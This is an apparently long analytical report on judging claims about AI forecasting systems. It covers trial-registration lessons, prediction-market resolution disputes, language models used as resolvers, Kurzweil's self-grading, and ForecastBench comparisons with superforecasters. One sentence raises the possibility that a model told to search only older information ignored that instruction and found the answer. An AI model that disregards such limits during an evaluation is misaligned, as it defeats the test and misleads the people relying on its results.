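A trial usually measures many things, such as symptoms after four weeks, symptoms after eight weeks, and hospital visits. Researchers are supposed to name one or two of these beforehand as the primary outcome, which readers should use to judge the treatment. If a useless drug is tested on ten independent measures, the chance that at least one shows a statistically significant benefit by luck is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22%, compared with 2.5% for a single measure. Measures taken from the same patients usually rise and fall together, which lowers the 22% somewhat. A researcher who picks the primary outcome after seeing the results can still make many failed trials look successful.

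Changing the analysis can have the same effect. Two trials of the antidepressant desvenlafaxine failed by the method the FDA used, but a journal article combined them and reported a significant benefit. The article used a different method to fill in data for patients who dropped out. When Turner and colleagues combined the two trials using the FDA's method, the effect was 0.10 and could have been chance (p = 0.27). Pooling the patients would therefore not have produced a significant result without the new method. The article did report the separate failures, starting on the fifth page of the results.

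The main remedy is advance registration. Since 2005, leading medical journals have required researchers to enter each trial in a public registry before the first patient joins, if they want to publish it there. Readers can then compare the planned outcomes with those reported in the article, and notice trials that were never published.

Sponsorship made much less difference after this rule took effect. In Oostrom's data it added 0.22 standard deviations to a drug's lead in trials published up to 2005, and about 0.07 in later ones. Among registered trials the estimated effect was zero, although only 12% of her sample was ever registered and the difference from unregistered trials was borderline statistically significant. During the same years, a 2007 US law required companies to report results, and lawsuits and critical studies made it riskier to hide a failure. Registration probably helped,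 but these data can't show how much of the improvement it caused.

### Did registration make the successes disappear?

The most striking evidence for registration comes from large trials of heart drugs and dietary supplements supported by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, found that 17 of the 30 trials published before 2000 showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with only two of the 25 published from 2000 on. All of the later trials had been registered before publication, and none of the earlier ones had.

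Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure. If the researchers had been able to choose their primary outcome after seeing the results, nearly half of the trials might have counted as successes, close to the earlier 57%. This kind of selection doesn't require a financial interest in the drug, since most of the money was public and researchers also want their trials to succeed.

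However, every trial before 2000 was unregistered and every later one was registered, so anything else that changed around 2000 could also explain the decline. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out some alternatives, such as tougher comparisons for the later drugs, since researchers used placebos about equally often in both periods. But companies were also finding fewer effective heart drugs, which could explain some of the decline.

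The trials had also begun to measure different things. Many of the early successful trials measured indirect signs of health, such as blood pressure or the width of an artery, while most of the later trials counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events, which are harder to prevent. This change does not explain the whole decline. Among trials with such events as their primary outcome, roughly 7 out of 14 succeeded before 2000 and 1 out of 21 afterwards.

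The timing of registration is a more serious problem. Funding for 18 of the 25 later trials began before 2000, when the registry opened. Their researchers registered before publication, as the study required, but could not have registered before starting work. Their registry entries are therefore weaker evidence that nobody chose the outcome after seeing data.

A success rate of 8% is also not typical of modern large trials. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* examined 120 very large trials, and 33 of them (28%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. The drop from 57% to 8% does not measure the share of successes that registration exposes as false.

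### Somebody has to compare the plan with the article

Registration only works if someone checks the published trial against its plan. For six weeks in late 2015, *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) compared every trial in five leading medical journals with its plan. All five journals had endorsed a guideline that allows researchers to change outcomes if they disclose the change, but 58 of the 67 trials broke this guideline. The articles correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and added 365 new outcomes without saying that these were new.

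The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. The New England Journal of Medicine and JAMA rejected every letter. The Lancet printed most of the letters it received, but took five months on average. Some editors disagreed with the guideline. One journal told the team that it used its own judgment about which outcomes to report, and another suggested that changes were acceptable if they did not affect the main results.

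That second argument has some merit, because Goldacre and colleagues counted departures from the plan without judging whether they made the treatment look better. Leaving out a minor measure to save space departs from the plan but may not mislead anyone. The New England Journal of Medicine, which rejected all 20 letters it received, had correctly reported 27 of 28 primary outcomes. In an earlier review that the team cites, changes favored statistically significant results in about half of the trials where researchers could judge this.

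Checking each trial also took between one and seven hours, partly because the plan and the article often described the same measure in different words. AI forecasts should be much quicker to check. If Larkfield registers 400 numbered questions and a scoring formula, a short program can find any missing question in seconds. This works only if the developer publishes the full list of questions and forecasts, which is a separate problem.

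Some journals go further and decide whether to publish a study before anyone knows its results. In this system, called Registered Reports, reviewers judge only the question and the methods. Turner and colleagues write that more than 300 journals offered it, but that major medical journals had been slow to adopt it. Registered Reports address unpublished failures more directly than registration does, because the journal has already agreed to print the result. An outsider who promises to post an AI system's score on a set date makes a similar commitment to publish the result whatever it is.

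### Does it matter if the judge knows the treatment?

Many medical outcomes need judgment. Two doctors can disagree about whether a wound has healed, and a doctor who knows the patient received the new treatment may be more inclined to say yes. In *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012) found 21 trials in which both blinded and unblinded assessors had judged the same outcome. Almost all of the 4,391 patients were assessed by both, so differences between patients could hardly explain a disagreement between the two kinds of assessor.

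The unblinded assessors were more optimistic about all patients, but especially about those on the new treatment. They recorded 35% fewer failures than the blinded assessors in the treated groups, and 18% fewer in the comparison groups. On average, this exaggerated the treatment's odds ratio by 36%, with a wide margin of error (4% to 57%). The odds ratio is the odds of failure with the treatment divided by the odds without it, so a true ratio of 0.80 would have looked like 0.51.

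In the typical trial, reclassifying just 3% of the patients would have removed the bias. Suppose 40 of 100 treated patients and 50 of 100 others fail to recover, a benefit of 10 percentage points. If an assessor generously counts six of the 40 treated patients (3% of all 200 patients) as recovered, the apparent benefit rises to 16 points.

A few judgment calls can similarly change a forecasting score. If Larkfield's system gives an event a 90% chance and it does not happen, the squared error is 0.81. If an employee decides that it did happen, the error falls to 0.01. Three such decisions in 100 questions would lower the average squared error, or Brier score, by 0.024, several times Bridgewater's reported lead over superforecasters.

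A much larger study found no such bias. *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020), known as MetaBLIND, compared blinded and unblinded trials of similar treatments. Its analysis of assessor blinding included 397 trials with subjective outcomes. The unblinded trials gave almost the same results as the blinded ones, with a ratio of 1.01 (margin of error 0.86 to 1.18), where 1 means no difference and a number below 1 means the unblinded trials exaggerated the treatment effect. More subjective outcomes did not show more bias either.

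Asbjørn Hróbjartsson led the first study and was the senior author of the second, so the two do not come from rival groups. *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes* explains why judging the same patients twice is more reliable than comparing different trials. Blinded trials may also be larger and better run, and a comparison between trials can confuse the effect of blinding with the effects of those differences. But Moustgaard and colleagues expected such differences to make blinding look more important than it is, so they do not easily explain why the second study found no difference. Misclassification could explain it, because the researchers often had to infer who was blinded from phrases such as "double blind", and errors in sorting the trials would hide a real difference.

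On the other hand, the 21 trials may be unusual. Most involved surgery or another procedure, and researchers are probably more likely to add a second, blinded assessor where they already suspect bias. The two studies also conflict less than their headline figures do, because an exaggeration of 10%, or a ratio of 0.90, falls within both margins of error.

*Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, an earlier review, found that unblinded assessors made no difference when objective and subjective outcomes were combined, but exaggerated benefits when outcomes were subjective. For yes-or-no outcomes, this is not new evidence, because the estimate is the same 0.64 that Hróbjartsson's team had found. The review also found exaggeration in subjective ratings on a scale and in the time until an event. Blinding probably matters for some judgments and not for others, which the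 average hides. Moustgaard and colleagues still recommend blinding. For forecasts, keeping the probabilities from the resolver would be most useful on questions such as whether a government made "significant concessions", and of almost no use on the closing price of oil.

### Where AI forecasting differs

Each of these problems has a counterpart in forecasting, but outsiders would not find them all equally easy to detect.

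| In a drug trial | In a forecasting test | Can an outsider detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| A weak opponent | A weak baseline, or a competitor's old version | Usually, by scoring a better baseline on the same questions |
| An unpublished trial | A test or version that the developer never mentions | Hardly ever |
| A switched outcome | A measure, end date or set of questions chosen after scoring | Only with a dated plan |
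| An assessor who knows the treatment | A resolver who has seen the forecast | Often, because the outcome is public |

The last row shows the most encouraging difference. Outsiders can't go back and check a patient's mood in the eighth week of a trial, so they must trust whoever recorded the rating. But anyone can look up who won an election, even years later, so a developer that recorded false outcomes for clear questions would run a large risk of being caught for a small gain.

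Forecasting tests cost far less than drug trials, which makes both selective reporting and independent testing easier. A late-stage drug trial costs $35 million on average, according to a figure that Oostrom cites. At the $8 that one FutureSearch forecast cost, a test with 400 questions comes to $3,200. Even a rich drug company can pay for only so many trials that it never reports, whereas an AI developer could run a hundred tests in a month and report one. Only 54 of Oostrom's 509 trials had no sponsored drug, and it would take little money to achieve a higher share of independent tests in forecasting. Outside testers would need new questions, though, because repeating the old test would be a backtest, with all the risks of leakage.

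The FDA's role is harder to replace. It has a nearly complete record of the trials behind a new drug because the company cannot sell the drug without submitting them. No AI developer needs approval to publish an accuracy figure, so nobody has a comparable record of the tests that came before it. A registry alone would not be enough. Oostrom could find results for only about a quarter of the registered antidepressant trials, and Turner and colleagues report that the US government had left uncollected more than $5 billion in fines for missing results.

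Nobody can yet say how large the sponsorship effect is in AI forecasting. Sponsorship accounted for about half of the average lead in psychiatric drug trials, but that doesn't justify halving a developer's claimed lead, because the effect in forecasting could be larger or smaller. Tests are cheap, so developers have more results to choose from than drug companies do, but public outcomes leave them less room to misjudge what happened. Measuring the effect would take a design like Oostrom's, with the developer and others each scoring the same version of a system many times against the same baseline. Oostrom had plenty of trials to compare because a drug's molecule stays the same for decades, whereas developers often replace an AI model within months, before outsiders have scored it even a few times.

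## Who should decide what happened?

If a system gives an event a 95% chance, its squared error is 0.0025 when the answer is yes and 0.9025 when the answer is no. In a test of 100 questions, resolving two disputed outcomes on such forecasts as yes rather than no therefore lowers the average Brier score by 0.018. Confident forecasts are affected most, because switching the outcome changes the squared error of a forecast *p* by |2*p* − 1|, which is 0.9 at 95%, 0.2 at 60% and 0 at 50%. Good systems make many confident forecasts, so a resolver who favors the developer can help them a lot.

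Annulling a question, which means leaving it unscored, helps nearly as much as winning the dispute. Suppose Larkfield averages 0.110 on 99 questions and gave the hundredth a 95% chance of resolving yes. Its average becomes 0.118 if that question resolves no, 0.109 if it resolves yes, and 0.110 if the resolver annuls it.

Open disputes are fairly rare. In *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, Nechepurenko (2026) counted 1,604 disputes among 159,447 proposed answers (about 1%) on Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet with cryptocurrency. Annulments are more common in tests of AI forecasters. Metaculus annulled 30 of the 327 questions (9%) in its spring 2026 tournament for bots, according to *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026).

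### How a question becomes disputable

Sometimes a word has no agreed boundary. Polymarket asked whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would appear in public in a suit between May 22 and June 30, 2025. He went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Some traders called this a suit, while others objected that it wasn't a matching set with a tie. The market resolved "no" after more than $200 million of trading, and the losing side complained that a few powerful voters had imposed a subjective reading. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) describe the case in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*

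In other disputes, the event is clear but the deadline is not. Strategy, a company that holds bitcoin, sold 32 bitcoins between May 26 and May 31, 2026, and disclosed the sale on June 1. Polymarket had asked whether it would sell any by May 31. The market resolved to "no", with 98.6% of the voting power in favor, according to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026). An analyst quoted by The Defiant complained that large holders "weaponize ambiguous rules". A correct forecast that Strategy would sell in May would therefore be scored as wrong if the scorer relied on Polymarket's result.

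An explicit rule doesn't always prevent a dispute. Kalshi, Polymarket's main rival, asked whether Ayatollah Ali Khamenei would leave office as Iran's supreme leader before March 1, 2026. Under its rules, the contracts would settle at the last price before his death if he died. Kalshi applied the rule after he was killed on February 28, and traders filed a $54 million lawsuit, according to Fox Business' *Prediction market Kalshi sued over $54M Iranian leader bets*. They alleged that the company had kept drawing in "yes" bets while reports of military strikes accumulated. Kalshi's chief executive replied that a market tied directly to a death could reward someone for causing it. The company refunded fees and net losses but didn't pay the winnings traders had expected, according to Yellow's *Kalshi Faces Class Action Over $54M Khamenei Market After Invoking 'Death Carveout'*.

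A developer who reuses such a question in a test has to score forecasts against an outcome that is neither 1 nor 0. If the last price had been 60 cents, a system that had given a 95% chance that Khamenei would leave office would have a squared error of 0.12, even though he was no longer in office.

Some events don't fit the outcomes a question allows. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) notes that Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi both won the 2024 World Blitz Championship in chess, but Polymarket could mark only one outcome as true. Agencies also revise their statistics, which can change the answer to a question. If a question asks whether jobless claims will average more than 395,000, the named source may first publish an estimate of 394,000 and later revise it to 396,000.

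The source needed to resolve a question can also disappear. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports that a US government shutdown stopped the data collection that one of FutureSearch's questions depended on. For two other questions, the permitted sources had never published the required figure. Metaculus had to resolve its 2021 question *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* as "Ambiguous" after the contest stopped running. It also annulled a 2025 question about an AI placing an order at Starbucks. A disappointed forecaster on Astral Codex Ten concluded that the hardest part is writing a question with all the necessary exceptions.

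Careful wording probably can't prevent every dispute. Wen and colleagues gave four language models the rules of 1,098 Polymarket questions, half of which had led to disputes, and asked them which ones had. The best model was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A good lawyer might notice problems that the models missed, but the researchers think most disputes come from conflicting reports and late confirmation, which nobody can foresee from the wording.

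### Authors, staff and voters

On Manifold, where people bet mostly with play money, the person who wrote a question usually resolves it. *Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community?* came with its author's promise not to bet on it. If nobody had run a suitable test by the end of 2025, it would resolve to the author's own "subjective credence" that an AI could have done it. A developer who resolved a claim about its own AI this way would be scoring itself by opinion. Authors also leave. The person who wrote *Will we get AGI before 2026?* deleted their account, and a moderator who had bet heavily on "no" had to help work out the criteria. The moderator disclosed the bet and, to avoid any accusation of bias, leaned towards the definition that seemed easier to satisfy. Leaning against one's own bet is also a bias, though the disclosure lets readers allow for it.

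Metaculus leaves the decision to its staff. They may edit any question at any time, but Metaculus promises in its *FAQ* to take great care when changing the terms after people have made forecasts. The *FAQ* also defines common phrases for all questions, so "before June 30", for example, always means before midnight UTC at the start of that day. At Kalshi, an internal team checks official sources named beforehand and a committee handles ambiguous cases, according to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026). These arrangements are quick, and everyone knows who is responsible, but the public has to trust one organization.

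Polymarket's international site mostly relies on UMA, a system run by the holders of a cryptocurrency of the same name. Someone proposes an answer and puts down a deposit. If nobody objects within a set period, usually two hours to two days, the answer stands. A first objection restarts the process, and a second leads to a vote, with one vote per token. Losing voters forfeit part of their stake to the winners.

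The penalty rewards voting with the majority, though it is meant to make people vote for the truth. A voter who believes the answer is yes but expects most others to vote no does better by voting no. Polymarket's question about whether Donald Trump would talk to Xi Jinping in March 2026 shows how this can work. Trump told reporters he had spoken to Xi, but Chinese state media never confirmed a conversation that month. *Polymarket's Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes* (Devor, 2026) reports that the odds of "yes" rose to 96.5% after a holder with about a tenth of the vote announced support for it. Polymarket then declared that there was no "consensus of credible reporting". Dozens of voters switched sides, and the market resolved "no".

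Many voters also have money on the result. Devor's newspaper, Barron's, took a random sample of 50 disputed markets and found voters with active bets in 36 of them. All of these voters voted the way they had bet. The bets may not have decided the votes, since someone who believes that a call took place will bet on it and vote for it. UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, replied that these votes had not changed any outcome. *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) reports that a Wall Street Journal analysis linked at least 60% of active voters to Polymarket accounts.

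A single token holder can have a large influence on a vote. In March 2025, a $7 million market on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with Trump resolved "yes" although there was no deal. CryptoSlate's *Polymarket faces backlash over resolving disputed $7 million Trump-Ukraine market* reports that one holder cast about 25% of the votes. Polymarket admitted that the result went against its users' expectations but refused refunds, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*. All UMA tokens together were worth about $46 million in May 2026, less than the trading volume of some single markets.

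In an AI test, a token vote at least takes the decision away from the developer, unless the developer owns tokens. A more common problem is that the question may change after the forecast. Nechepurenko counted 1,549 official clarifications on Polymarket, most of them issued after the question had opened. Many were probably helpful, and his data don't show how often the outcome was already known. But a system that made its forecast before a clarification may have answered a slightly different question.

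Settling questions from a named public dataset avoids most of these problems. In September 2025 Polymarket began settling questions about asset prices with an automatic data feed, as FinanceFeeds' *Polymarket Integrates Chainlink to Enhance Market Resolution* reports. Nobody has to vote on what the price of bitcoin was at noon. But relying on datasets limits the range of questions, because no dataset records whether a government made a serious concession. Bosse and colleagues add that questions from recurring data tend to be trivial or closely related to one another.

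### Can a language model decide?

Language models can read the rules, search the news and answer thousands of questions cheaply. Researchers have measured their errors in several ways:

| Resolver | Questions | Compared with | Wrong or in disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, tested by Chainlink | 1,660 Polymarket outcomes | Polymarket's result | 0.3% on sports, 15–16% on politics and cryptocurrency |
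| Three models voting (Kota) | 1,189 from Kalshi | Kalshi's decision | 16.6% |
| The same models, when unanimous and confident | 47% of those | Kalshi's decision | 2.1% |
| Best of five models (Wen and colleagues) | 259 disputed Polymarket questions | The final UMA result | 10.4% |
| Four-agent system (Bosse and colleagues) | 100 out of 1,499 | A human expert | 4% |

The rates are hard to compare because the questions and the standard for a correct answer differ. Chainlink scored its own results in *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development*, and it sells the kind of data service it tested. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes where models struggle, such as deciding which of two announcements came first or counting how often Trump said a phrase at a rally. Wen and colleagues measured agreement with token holders, who may have been wrong. They also told the models to search only for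 information from before each decision, but a model that ignored this instruction could have found the result.

Kota's models were fairly cheap and worked from at most ten search results, so a current system would probably do better. His most useful finding is that resolvers did better when they voted without discussing the question first. When the three models answered separately and then voted, they were right 83.4% of the time. This was only slightly better than the best single model, because the models tended to make the same mistakes (their errors had correlations of 0.53 to 0.69). When they discussed the question first, accuracy fell to about 76%, because confident models talked others out of correct answers.

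Bosse and colleagues used three copies of a research agent built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 as a tiebreaker. In the sample of 100 questions, the human expert found two wrong answers and two questions that the system should have annulled. With a sample that small, the true error rate could be anywhere from 1.6% to 9.8%. The system seems especially bad at annulling. The expert annulled 3 of the 100 questions, which suggests about 45 in the full set, but the system annulled only five. The Gemini agents alone would have annulled none, because they tended to accept a search result without checking whether the rules allowed that source.

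Gemini 3 Pro was also the best forecaster in the same study, with a Brier score of 0.134, compared with 0.149 for GPT-5. If a model misreads a question in the same way when it forecasts and when it resolves, the mistake improves its score. Such mistakes are unlikely to explain the whole 0.015 gap. When two forecasts differ by 15 percentage points, resolving the question incorrectly shifts the comparison by 0.30, so errors on 2% of the questions could add at most about 0.006, even if every one favored Gemini. A resolver from another company would still be safer.

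Random errors in deciding outcomes also matter, because they make real differences between systems look smaller. Suppose one system always gives 95% to the correct answer and another always gives 80%. Their true scores are 0.0025 and 0.04. If the resolver gets a random 4% of the outcomes wrong, the scores become 0.0385 and 0.064, and the better system's lead shrinks by about a third.

### Ray Kurzweil grades himself

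Few forecasters have publicly judged a full set of their own predictions that outsiders then judged again. The inventor Ray Kurzweil is an exception. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* described the world of 2009, and Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, counted 147 predictions for that year. He judged 115 of them entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. By his own judgment, then, 86% were entirely or essentially correct.

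In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) asked volunteers to judge the same book. He split the predictions into 172 statements, and nine volunteers made 531 assessments on a five-point scale from true to false. They rated 42% of the statements true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. A separate group of volunteers was harsher, rating 30% true and 57% false.

Kurzweil's reasoning shows how an author can give himself a score of 86% without inventing any facts. He had predicted that computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", and counted this as correct because people carried devices in their pockets and wore iPods as pins. He defended his prediction that most portable computers would lack keyboards by counting cameras and music players as computers. He called predictions "essentially correct" when they had not come true by 2009 but, in his view, were only a few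 years away. When a prediction is vague, the person who made it can easily remember having meant something that did happen.

Armstrong told his volunteers to allow two extra years, until 2011, but to give no benefit of the doubt when a statement was ambiguous. He asked them to imagine how a reader in 1999 would have understood it. Some of the gap therefore comes from a stricter standard, and some volunteers may not have known about recent products. The two sides also divided the text differently. With all these differences, we can't tell how much of the gap came from self-interest.

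Still, the two groups of volunteers differed by 12 percentage points, and Kurzweil scored himself 44 points higher than the more generous group did. His own grades also varied. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reproduces an earlier self-assessment of 108 predictions from the book, in which he counted 102, or 94%, as entirely or essentially correct. Luu notes in *futurist predictions* that others often repeat the 86% figure.

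Kurzweil's predictions are close to a worst case for self-resolution because they contained words such as "common" and had no fixed criteria. Most AI forecasting questions have both a date and a source. A developer that resolved its own questions about election winners could not move its score by 44 points.

### Outcomes the developer can influence or know early

In early 2026 Metaculus asked the bots in its tournament whether OpenAI would file the first papers for a stock market listing before March 15. Many of the bots ran on OpenAI's models. The ten highest-placed bot makers who answered a Metaculus survey had all used GPT-5.2 or a later version.

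This was probably harmless. Seven of the ten leading bot makers were hobbyists, and renting a model doesn't give anyone access to its developer's plans. But if OpenAI had entered a system of its own, some of its staff would have known the answer or been able to change it by delaying the papers. The test would still have looked live, since the public didn't know the outcome.

AI companies have even more control over questions about their products. Polymarket asked whether OpenAI's next GPT model would debut on Chatbot Arena's leaderboard with a score of at least 1460. Traders put the chance at 85% in July 2026, according to Orrery's *Will the next GPT model released by OpenAI debut at a score*. A company that can test versions privately on Chatbot Arena may know the score before release and can choose which version to release. Metaculus has asked about the highest score on another AI index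 and about how many leading AI labs will mention animal welfare in their models' guidelines.

Metaculus tries to avoid questions that would reward illegal or harmful acts, but postponing a product is neither illegal nor harmful. The problem also isn't limited to AI companies. Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Iran Bets Draw Fresh Dispute and Insider Scrutiny* (2026) reports that well-timed bets by new accounts on a ceasefire between the United States and Iran led analysts to look for inside information.

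A few such questions are enough to matter. If Larkfield knows the answers to five of 100 questions and would otherwise have scored 0.12 on each, its average improves by 0.006, nearly twice Bridgewater's lead over superforecasters. An outsider should therefore remove questions about the developer, its investors, its suppliers and its large customers before the test starts. For a big AI company, this could exclude questions about much of the AI industry, where the company may also have real expertise. The organizer could keep those questions and report their scores separately.

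### A procedure for resolving questions

No existing arrangement has all the safeguards that a close contest needs, but an organizer could combine them:

1. Before anyone forecasts, the organizer publishes the criteria, the source and a backup source. The rules also specify the time zone, whether later revisions count, and what happens if the event half occurs.
2. Two resolvers separately choose yes, no or annul. They see the question and the evidence, but not the forecasts, the market price or each other's answers.
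3. A third person, who also can't see the forecasts, settles any disagreement.
4. The developer and someone representing the baseline may appeal within a fixed time, using only the wording and the evidence.
5. The organizer publishes a list of all annulled questions, with the reasons and with scores calculated both ways.

The fourth step needs someone on each side because a developer will appeal only the decisions that hurt it. Suppose the resolvers make four mistakes, two that help Larkfield and two that harm it. If only Larkfield can appeal, it will get the two harmful mistakes corrected and leave the other two in place. Although each correction would be justified, the final score would be less fair than before.

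Bosse and colleagues' expert needed 13 minutes per question, even with help from AI. At that rate, two people who each resolve the same 400 questions would need about 173 hours in total. If models settled the questions on which they were unanimous and confident, and these made up 47% of the set, as they did for Kota, the total would fall to about 92 hours. At Kota's error rate, about four of the 188 automatic answers would be wrong, so someone should check a random sample. Alternatively, a model could replace one of the two people on every question. Replacing both is riskier, because models make similar mistakes and rarely annul questions.

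An organizer who controls the forecasts can easily hide them from the resolvers. The market price of a famous question is harder to hide from a resolver who reads the news. Evidence from medical trials is mixed on how much blinding helps, but resolvers don't need to see the forecasts to do their job.

Calculating the scores both ways shows whether the annulments could have decided the result. Suppose Larkfield scores 0.110 on 97 clear questions and the market price scores 0.115, for a total lead of 0.485. The resolvers annulled three more questions, which would have changed that lead as follows:

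| Annulled question | Larkfield's forecast | Market price | Change if yes | Change if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 70% | +0.08 | −0.32 |
| B | 20% | 30% | −0.15 | +0.05 |
| C | 60% | 50% | +0.09 | −0.11 |

Depending on the answers to the three annulled questions, Larkfield's average score over all 100 questions would be anywhere from 0.007 ahead to 0.001 behind. Larkfield would fall behind only if all three went against it, so the annulments are unlikely to have decided the comparison. However, its lead of 0.005 on the other 97 questions could easily be luck.

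## What have outside scorers of AI forecasts found?

Two organizations regularly score AI forecasts against those of very good human forecasters in live tests. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters. Metaculus runs FutureEval, which compares bots with its own professional forecasters. In 2024, when the Center for AI Safety announced its "superhuman" bot, both found the humans clearly ahead. By late 2026 neither could find a reliable difference. The two use different questions, human forecasters and scoring methods, so their agreement is fairly strong evidence that most of the gap has closed. People still dispute whether it has closed completely.

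### Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

ForecastBench issues 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Half are "dataset questions", which a program generates from public data such as economic statistics, share prices and counts of violent events. One example is whether the Philippines would have more riots than usual over a 30-day period. The other half are "market questions", such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030, taken from the forecasting sites Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that the overall score gives each half equal weight.

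ForecastBench adjusts scores for difficulty because today's AI systems have answered none of the questions that the superforecasters answered in July 2024. On a market question, it subtracts the market price's Brier score, or squared error, from the forecaster's. If a system gives 80% to an event that happens and the market price was 70%, the system's squared error is 0.04, the market's is 0.09, and the system's adjusted score is −0.05. A negative score means the system beat the market. The superforecasters' adjusted score is −0.0173, according to Dominus, so an AI system that beats the 2026 market by 0.0173 counts as equally good.

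This comparison assumes the market is as hard to beat as it was in 2024. If traders have become more accurate since then, perhaps because they use AI themselves, beating them by 0.0173 now takes more skill, and the comparison is unfair to the new systems. If traders have become less accurate, the comparison is unfair to the superforecasters.

Dataset questions have no market price, so ForecastBench compares forecasters who answered different questions by using models that answered some of each forecaster's questions. Suppose superforecasters beat an older model by 0.03, and a year later a new system also beats that model by 0.03. ForecastBench would then rate the new system equal to the superforecasters. But the older model's knowledge is a year further out of date, so it forecasts worse and is easier to beat. To limit this, the institute drops models from its difficulty estimates once they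 are more than a year past their training cutoff. That probably removes most of the distortion, but a model can get noticeably worse within a year, and comparing 2024 forecasts with 2026 forecasts requires a chain of more than one model.

Since March 2026 the leaderboard has shown a "Brier Index", which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score). Always saying 50% gives an index of 50, and perfect foresight gives 100. Harford (2026) explains in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that a forecaster who gives 68.9% to every event that happens and 31.1% to every event that doesn't would score 68.9. When he wrote, superforecasters scored 68.9 overall, the best specialized AI systems 68.8, ordinary people 62.8, and general-purpose language models a little over 61.

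A new system joins the main leaderboard after 50 days. Until then it appears only on a preliminary board, which covers dataset questions and ranks systems after about ten days. In March 2026 four Google DeepMind models were ahead of the superforecasters on that board, and some commentators said that AI had caught up. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reports that only one of the four was still ahead in April, after more questions had resolved.

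Developers can also enter anonymously. In July one anonymous system ranked above the superforecasters on market questions. Anonymity probably encourages companies to take part, since a bad result won't embarrass them. But it also lets a company see its rank before deciding whether to identify itself, so the systems developers advertise may be better, or luckier, than a typical entry.

### What "indistinguishable" means

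In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, the superforecasters would do at least this well against it 41% of the time by luck. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind.

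A high p-value can mean that two forecasters are equally good or that the test was too small to tell them apart. ForecastBench has plenty of AI forecasts but few human ones. By August, only 57 of the market questions answered by the superforecasters had resolved, compared with 521 results on dataset questions. Market and dataset questions have equal weight overall, so each market question counts about nine times as much as a dataset result.

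On market questions, Cassi's system had an adjusted score of −0.0220 and the superforecasters had −0.0173. Lower is better, so Cassi's system led by 0.0047. Dominus gives a margin of error of about 0.017 for each score, which works out to about 0.024 for the difference. Cassi's system could therefore be nearly 0.03 better than the superforecasters on such questions, or 0.02 worse. Good Judgment calculated that in April the superforecasters led the best AI system on market questions by 0.02. The July result is therefore compatible with no progress since April, although that isn't the most likely explanation.

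The overall scores Harford reported, 68.9 and 68.8, differ by only about 0.0006 in Brier score. By the earlier formula for sample sizes, confirming a difference that small could take nearly 400,000 questions. No group of people could answer that many, and the difference is too small to matter to anyone choosing a forecaster.

ForecastBench gives much better evidence about the trend. In autumn 2025 the best model trailed the superforecasters by 0.020. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds reported in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that the gap was 0.017 by early 2026. They extended the trend on their institute's leaderboard and predicted that AI would catch up on dataset questions in June 2026, on market questions in August, and overall in November. These predictions were fairly accurate. AI caught up on dataset questions in May and on market questions at the end of June, and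 by the autumn it was within 0.1 index points of the superforecasters overall.

### A human score from July 2024

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, replied to the July announcement within days. Its reply, *Not So Fast*, argues that ForecastBench compares constantly improving AI systems with a "frozen human baseline". The institute agrees that the comparison becomes less reliable over time, but the two disagree about how much this matters.

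The old score is still a reasonable standard for market questions if superforecasters still beat markets by as much as they did in 2024, and a little new evidence suggests they do. The day before the November 2026 elections, Good Judgment recorded its superforecasters' probabilities and Polymarket's prices for 16 US Senate races. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) gives Brier scores of 0.086 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for Polymarket. The lead of 0.015 is close to the 0.0173 from 2024.

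But Good Judgment scored itself, and 16 races on one night are a small sample, particularly since a national swing affects all of them. About 40% of the lead comes from Iowa, where the superforecasters gave the Democrat a 52% chance, Polymarket gave him 43%, and he won. The scores are also based on the Democrat winning Alaska, which was still too close to call. If she lost, the superforecasters' lead would grow to 0.022.

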